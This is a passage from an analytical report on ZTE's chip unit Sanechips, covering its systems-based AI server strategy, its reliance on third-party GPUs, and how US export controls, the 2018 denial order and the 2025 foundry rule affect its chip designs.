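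There are a few weak hints in the other direction. The brochure includes "high-performance XPU" in its map of Sanechips' products, but XPU is a loose term for almost any kind of processor, and the only computing chip the brochure goes on to describe is Zhufeng. ZTE also plans to speed up the large-scale use of its "self-developed computing chips" (自研算力芯片) alongside its supernodes. The term could refer to an accelerator, but Huatai uses 算力芯片 for a group consisting of Zhufeng and Dinghai.

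In the brochure, ZTE also offers "chip customisation" to internet companies that order custom servers. This might mean designing a new chip for a customer, or just fitting the chip the customer prefers. ZTE does not name any customised chip. A confidential project for one customer could easily be missing from a brochure or a stock-exchange filing, so none of this rules out an accelerator in development.

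On 29 June 2026, Sanechips registered a wholly owned subsidiary in Nanjing, 南京克瑞斯半导体技术有限公司, with registered capital of RMB 100 million, according to 钛媒体's *中兴通讯在南京成立半导体技术公司，注册资本1亿*. The subsidiary's registered business includes designing integrated circuits. Registered capital is the amount an owner commits to put in, not the amount spent so far, and the registration does not identify any chip the company will design.

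ZTE also bought shares in Iluvatar CoreX (天数智芯), a GPU designer and one of the 14 suppliers, for RMB 48 million in the first half of 2026 and sold some of them. The remaining 151,000 shares were worth RMB 65 million at the end of June. This looks like a small financial investment and would not give ZTE control over the supply of GPUs.

### Whether the systems approach is enough

ZTE's executives argue that connecting and coordinating chips now matters more than the speed of any single chip. Xie Junshi, an executive vice president, compares AI infrastructure to telecoms, where engineers also have to make a large, complicated system work as a whole. His argument appears in Cheng's *ZTE redraws growth strategy beyond telecoms as AI demand builds*, a promotional article that says ZTE does not compete directly at the chip layer.

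The best evidence for this view is Huatai's comparison of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Each Huawei accelerator has about a third of the computing power of its Nvidia counterpart, but the whole Huawei system reaches 300 petaFLOPS in a 16-bit format, against Nvidia's 180. A good network can therefore make up for weaker chips, and ZTE's greatest expertise is in networks.

But Huawei did this with 384 accelerators instead of 72, and a company taking the same approach would need far more accelerators. Huawei designs its own, and Alibaba also showed a system with its own processors at the Shanghai conference, but ZTE would have to buy the extra chips from suppliers that may be short of manufacturing capacity.

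Supporting many suppliers reduces that risk. If one supplier runs short, ZTE can offer a customer another company's GPUs, provided the customer's software can move too. ZTE claims that its migration tools get a model working on new hardware in one to five days and working well within 15 days. Huanqiu reports that ZTE moved its own programming model from "NV" to "BR" hardware, almost certainly from Nvidia to Biren. This is a useful demonstration, but ZTE controlled both the model and the tools, so an outside customer's software might take longer.

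Dependence on other companies' GPUs also affects profit. In the first half of 2026, ZTE's revenue from government and corporate customers grew by 43.5%, mainly because of servers and storage, but its gross margin there was 15.8%, compared with 38.1% on equipment for telecoms operators. Huatai attributes the low server margins to third-party processors and expects them to improve as ZTE uses more of its own chips. The government and corporate margin rose by 7.6 percentage points from a year earlier. ZTE credits better margins on servers and storage, but does not say whether Sanechips' chips were the reason.

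The systems approach makes sense for a company with strong networking chips and no announced accelerator. Sanechips could earn money from every cabinet that uses its DPUs and switch chips, whichever GPU the customer picks. However, the open design that lets ZTE change GPU suppliers also lets customers choose another company's switch chips, so Sanechips will have to compete for that business.

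## US export controls: what the legal documents mean for Sanechips

Some US export controls apply to a named company, whatever it wants to buy, while others apply to a type of chip, whichever Chinese company designed it. ZTE lost access to US suppliers under a company-specific control in 2018 and is on probation until June 2028. Since late 2024, the chip-based controls have mattered more to Sanechips because they affect which designs TSMC or Samsung can make for it.

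### ZTE's penalties from 2016 to 2018

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, put ZTE on the Entity List on 8 March 2016. Suppliers then needed a licence to send it anything covered by US export rules. Steptoe's *BIS Adds Four ZTE Entities to the Entity List* lists the four companies as ZTE Corporation, ZTE Kangxun, Beijing 8-Star and the Iranian company ZTE Parsian. Sanechips was not included. Later that month, the bureau issued a temporary general licence that let trade with ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun continue.

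The case was mainly about Iran. ZTE admitted 380 violations, including sales of US-controlled routers, microprocessors and servers to Iranian customers. Of these, 96 were for trying to obstruct the investigation, including by setting up a team of employees to destroy or hide records. In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $892 million, with another $300 million suspended, according to the Justice Department's *ZTE Corporation Pleads Guilty*.

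The settlement also included a seven-year denial order, which would bar ZTE from transactions involving items under US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the order on condition that ZTE committed no further violations. The bureau's *Removal of Certain Persons From the Entity List* (2017) then took ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun off the list. Beijing 8-Star and ZTE Parsian stayed on it, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

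ZTE broke the conditions within months. It had told the US government that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees and officials over the violations. But it did not send the promised letters of reprimand until March 2018, after the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for records, and all but one of the people concerned had received their 2016 bonuses. These details come from the bureau's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, which took effect on 15 April 2018 and was due to run until 13 March 2025.

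ZTE had warned the bureau that such a ban "would effectively destroy the Company". The order cut ZTE off from chips, software and components and forced it to halt major operations (Freifeld and Lynch, 2025, *Exclusive-China’s ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US*, Reuters). President Trump, who was negotiating a trade deal with China, spoke up for the company.

The bureau lifted the ban on 13 July 2018, after ZTE had paid $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow at a US bank. The new civil penalty was $1.761 billion, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018), including the escrow money and $361 million that ZTE had already paid in 2017. ZTE paid US authorities about $1.89 billion in total in 2017 and 2018.

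The 2018 deal also included a new, suspended denial order lasting ten years. If the bureau decides that ZTE has broken its probation, the ten years start on the date of that decision. A decision in 2027 could therefore leave ZTE under the denial order until 2037.

### Why the 2018 order threatened chip design

The denial order covered any "commodity, software or technology" subject to US export rules, and "technology" includes technical information such as design data. According to *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018), an alert from the law firm Wiley, US producers could not supply even off-the-shelf components or commercial software.

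That is a serious problem for a fabless company. Most advanced chip designers use software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, whose design-software business is largely American. They typically license it for a fixed period and need updates as foundries change their manufacturing rules. A company could stockpile processors before a ban, but its design software would gradually become useless as licences expired and foundries introduced new process nodes.

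The order named ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun but not Sanechips. This would have given Sanechips only limited protection, because ZTE was its majority owner and by far its largest customer. The order covered ZTE's agents and barred ZTE from benefiting, even indirectly, from a prohibited transaction. The bureau could also extend the order to affiliates after giving notice. A US software company that kept supplying Sanechips would have been taking a considerable legal risk.

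In 2018 a chip made in Taiwan to a Chinese design was often outside US jurisdiction, even if the foundry used American equipment. In May 2020 the bureau extended US controls to such chips made for Huawei through the "foreign direct product" rule, which it tightened that August. Under this rule, a chip made abroad with US technology or equipment can count as a US-controlled item. Every leading foundry uses such equipment, so TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei.

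This rule applies to companies marked "footnote 1" on the Entity List. Huawei companies have that mark, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *US Significantly Expands Export Control Restricted Party Lists to Reach Affiliates*. ZTE Corporation had been off the list since 2017, so the rule did not stop TSMC from making 7nm chips for Sanechips.

### ZTE's legal position now

Freifeld and Lynch reported that ZTE was still buying from Intel, AMD and other American companies in December 2025, and that the US could reimpose a ban. This suggests that ZTE Corporation was not on the Entity List then, although a listed company can sometimes buy under licence. The bureau adds names several times a year, so only the current list can confirm the status of ZTE or Sanechips.

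In September 2025 the bureau extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones, but that November it suspended the rule for a year. ZTE owns all of Sanechips, so if ZTE returned to the list while the rule was in force, Sanechips would automatically face the same restrictions. The old listings of Beijing 8-Star and ZTE Parsian would not restrict Sanechips, because the rule extends restrictions only from owners to their subsidiaries.

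The Pentagon maintains a separate list of Chinese military companies. Being listed mainly affects a company's Defense Department contracts and reputation, and would not by itself stop a foundry from making Sanechips' chips.

The more immediate legal risk is a bribery investigation. According to the two unnamed sources in the Reuters report, the Justice Department was examining whether ZTE had paid foreign officials to win contracts in South America and elsewhere, and ZTE might pay more than $1 billion to settle. One source said it could be $2 billion or more. The latest suspected bribery dated from 2018. Any settlement would need the Chinese government's approval.

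The Commerce Department's role matters more to Sanechips than the fine. One source said the department was reviewing the same facts to see whether ZTE had violated the 2018 agreement. If it finds a violation, it can activate the suspended ten-year ban, which would again threaten Sanechips' access to design software. ZTE confirmed that it was in contact with the Justice Department and said it opposed all corruption.

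No settlement appears to have become public since. The litigation section of ZTE's 2025 annual report, published in March 2026, describes a property dispute but not the US investigation. The omission is weak evidence about the investigation's progress, because the investigation had not become a court case.

### How the US measures an AI chip

The chip-based controls began in October 2022. The bureau reset their performance limits a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

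TPP = peak TOPS × bit length of the operation.

If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest value that any of them gives. A chip that delivers 100 TOPS with 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 800 and would need 600 TOPS at 8 bits to reach the main threshold of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, has a TPP of 4,992.

Multiplying by bit length largely removes the advantage of quoting performance in a smaller number format. ZTE doesn't state the number format of the performance figures for its AI products, so their TPP can only be given as a range. The table shows the TPP each figure would imply in three common formats.

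| ZTE product and published figure | TPP if 4-bit | TPP if 8-bit | TPP if 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card in optical-access unit, 100 TOPS | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Business gateway, 133 "T" | 532 | 1,064 | 2,128 |
| Home screen, 4 TOPS | 16 | 32 | 64 |

A second test covers smaller chips, since a customer could link many of them together. It divides a chip's TPP by its die area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls under the strictest control if the result is 5.92 or more. A data-centre chip with 200 TOPS at 8 bits has a TPP of 1,600, so it would fall under this control if its die were smaller than about 270 mm².

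Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. ZTE's gateway and home screen are therefore well below the performance limits in any of these formats, and the optical-access card probably is too. A competitive data-centre accelerator from Sanechips would probably exceed them.

The US also puts companies that design such accelerators on its Entity List. In October 2023 the bureau added 13 Chinese entities involved in advanced computing chips and restricted their access to foreign foundries. They included companies in the Biren and Moore Threads groups, both of which supply GPUs for ZTE's servers. If Sanechips launched a powerful accelerator, it could face the same restrictions, which would also put its telecoms chips at risk.

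### The TSMC halt and the foundry rule

Performance limits work only if the foundry knows what it is making. In October 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made die in a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC had not been allowed to supply Huawei since 2020. Reuters reported that the die matched one ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

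In November the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping certain chips to Chinese customers. According to Reuters, the order covered chips at 7nm or below for AI accelerators and GPUs, and took effect on 11 November. Such a letter can impose a licence requirement on one company without a public rule, so outsiders have had to rely on press reports for the order's terms.

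The main reports did not name Sanechips among the affected customers. Their description would not obviously cover a base-station chip, though TSMC may have checked other Chinese orders more carefully. In that quarter's newsletter to business partners, ZTE said it had discussed new US rules with several "internationally renowned chip manufacturers" and had ensured a stable supply of core products. These manufacturers could have been foundries or companies that sell finished chips, such as Intel.

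The Bureau of Industry and Security followed with a public rule in January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Foundries had previously watched for packages with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory used beside AI accelerators. The bureau found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die just below the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful.

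The bureau therefore reversed the burden of proof. A logic chip made at 16/14nm or a more advanced node now counts as a restricted data-centre AI chip unless it qualifies for one of three exceptions:

- The designer is on a US-approved list or meets the conditions for an "authorized" designer.
- The foundry packages the chip outside China and Macau (or any other country under a US arms embargo) and confirms that the transistor count is below the limit.
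- A packaging firm on a US-approved list confirms the count.

The limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package, so splitting a design into chiplets does not get around it. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

Sanechips cannot use the first exception because the bureau excludes designers that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. Nokia, one of ZTE's main rivals in base stations, is on the approved list and can clear a large chip on that basis. Sanechips has to clear each design by its transistor count.

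The presumption has changed little. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) corrected an error in the related licence table that February. In May it announced plans to withdraw a separate rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, but this did not repeal the foundry rule. In mid-2026 the bureau issued more guidance on advanced computing. The English version of ZTE's newsletter describes the effect on the company as "limited", while the Chinese version calls it 可控, or manageable.

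### Which Sanechips designs could get through?

A foundry would have to presume that a hypothetical 7nm base-station chip with 10 billion transistors was a restricted AI chip because of its process node, even if the chip did no significant AI work.

Suppose TSMC makes and packages the chip in Taiwan. TSMC can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the process's transistor density by the die area, which usually overstates the true count. At an illustrative 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a 150 mm² die would count as 13.5 billion transistors. This is below 30 billion, so the presumption would no longer apply and the chip would not need an AI-chip licence. TSMC would still have to investigate if it had other reasons to doubt the customer's account.

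ASE Technology, the Taiwanese firm that press reports linked to ZTE's 7nm chip, could also provide the confirmation because it is on the approved packaging list. If Sanechips instead had the bare die shipped to a packaging firm headquartered in China, that firm could not provide the confirmation, and the presumption would remain even though the chip was the same.

ZTE's larger data-centre chips may exceed the transistor limit. ZTE has not published transistor counts for Zhufeng, its 128-core server processor, or Lingyun, its 51.2-terabit switch chip, but similar products are well above the limit. Alibaba's Yitian 710, another 128-core Arm processor, has about 60 billion transistors. Nvidia's Spectrum-4, a switch chip with the same capacity as Lingyun, has about 100 billion.

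If Zhufeng or Lingyun is similar and uses an advanced node, a foundry such as TSMC would need a US licence to make it for Sanechips, even though neither chip is an AI accelerator. The foundry rule may be a minor burden for ZTE's base stations but a serious obstacle for its data-centre business. Sanechips could use smaller dies in separate packages, but would lose some speed and efficiency. It could also turn to SMIC, which US controls constrain mainly by limiting the equipment it can buy.

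### The 2025 controls on design software

In late May 2025 the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to supply chip-design software to China. This requirement went well beyond the controls on AI chips, because engineers use much of the same software to design router and car chips. It could affect Sanechips even if the company was not on any list.

The department withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade arrangement with China. The requirement lasted about six weeks, probably too short to do much damage to a chip project that takes years. ZTE's newsletter for the quarter, issued by its export-control chief, mentions "additional measures" against China's chip and AI industries but does not name design software or describe any disruption.

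A narrower control from 2022 remained in place after the withdrawal. It covers software specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors, the type foundries have introduced at around 3nm and below. Sanechips does not need that software for a conventional 7nm or 5nm design, but the control could become a problem if the company tried to move to the newest nodes.

### Bans on ZTE equipment in the US

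Several other US measures restrict sales of ZTE's equipment, not the company's access to American technology. A 2018 defence law restricts federal agencies' purchases of ZTE telecoms equipment and their contracts with companies that use it. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, barred operators from spending certain federal subsidies on ZTE equipment. In 2022 it stopped approving new ZTE telecoms equipment for the US market.

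Congress has also funded a programme to help small operators replace their ZTE and Huawei equipment. These measures reduce the number of base stations and routers ZTE can sell, and so the number of chips it needs from Sanechips. But a foundry can still legally make chips for ZTE routers, even though American operators can't use federal subsidies to buy those routers.

### Do the controls slow Sanechips or push it towards Chinese suppliers?

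The best evidence that controls can slow Sanechips is what happened to ZTE in 2018. The foundry rule is less dramatic, but it limits the size of chip that Sanechips can order abroad and where it can have the chip packaged. No Sanechips product is publicly known to have missed its launch because of the rule. ZTE's 5nm plan seems to have already slipped by early 2022, before the first chip-based AI controls, so those controls cannot explain the original delay.

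ZTE's own account is more reassuring. ZTE again reported stable supplies of core products in the first quarter of 2025, when the foundry rule took effect, and held talks with "global core chip suppliers" in early 2026, according to its newsletter.

ZTE wrote these newsletters for partners who wanted assurance that it was safe to deal with, and it did not mention Sanechips' foundry orders in them.

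There is more visible evidence that controls push ZTE towards Chinese suppliers. ZTE says it is speeding up domestic sourcing of optical components and chips, and its servers accept GPUs from many Chinese designers. Huawei is the clearest precedent. After losing access to TSMC's manufacturing in 2020, it released a phone in 2023 with a 7nm processor made by SMIC. However, China's state-owned telecom operators also favour domestic technology, so ZTE would have a commercial reason to buy Chinese parts even if the US relaxed its rules. ZTE also still buys from American companies where it can.

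Both effects are plausible for Sanechips, over different periods. In the next few years, switching to Chinese foundries would probably leave Sanechips with scarcer manufacturing capacity and less efficient chips, particularly for data centres. But each large order it has to place in China gives a Chinese foundry more revenue and experience, which could make later US controls less effective.
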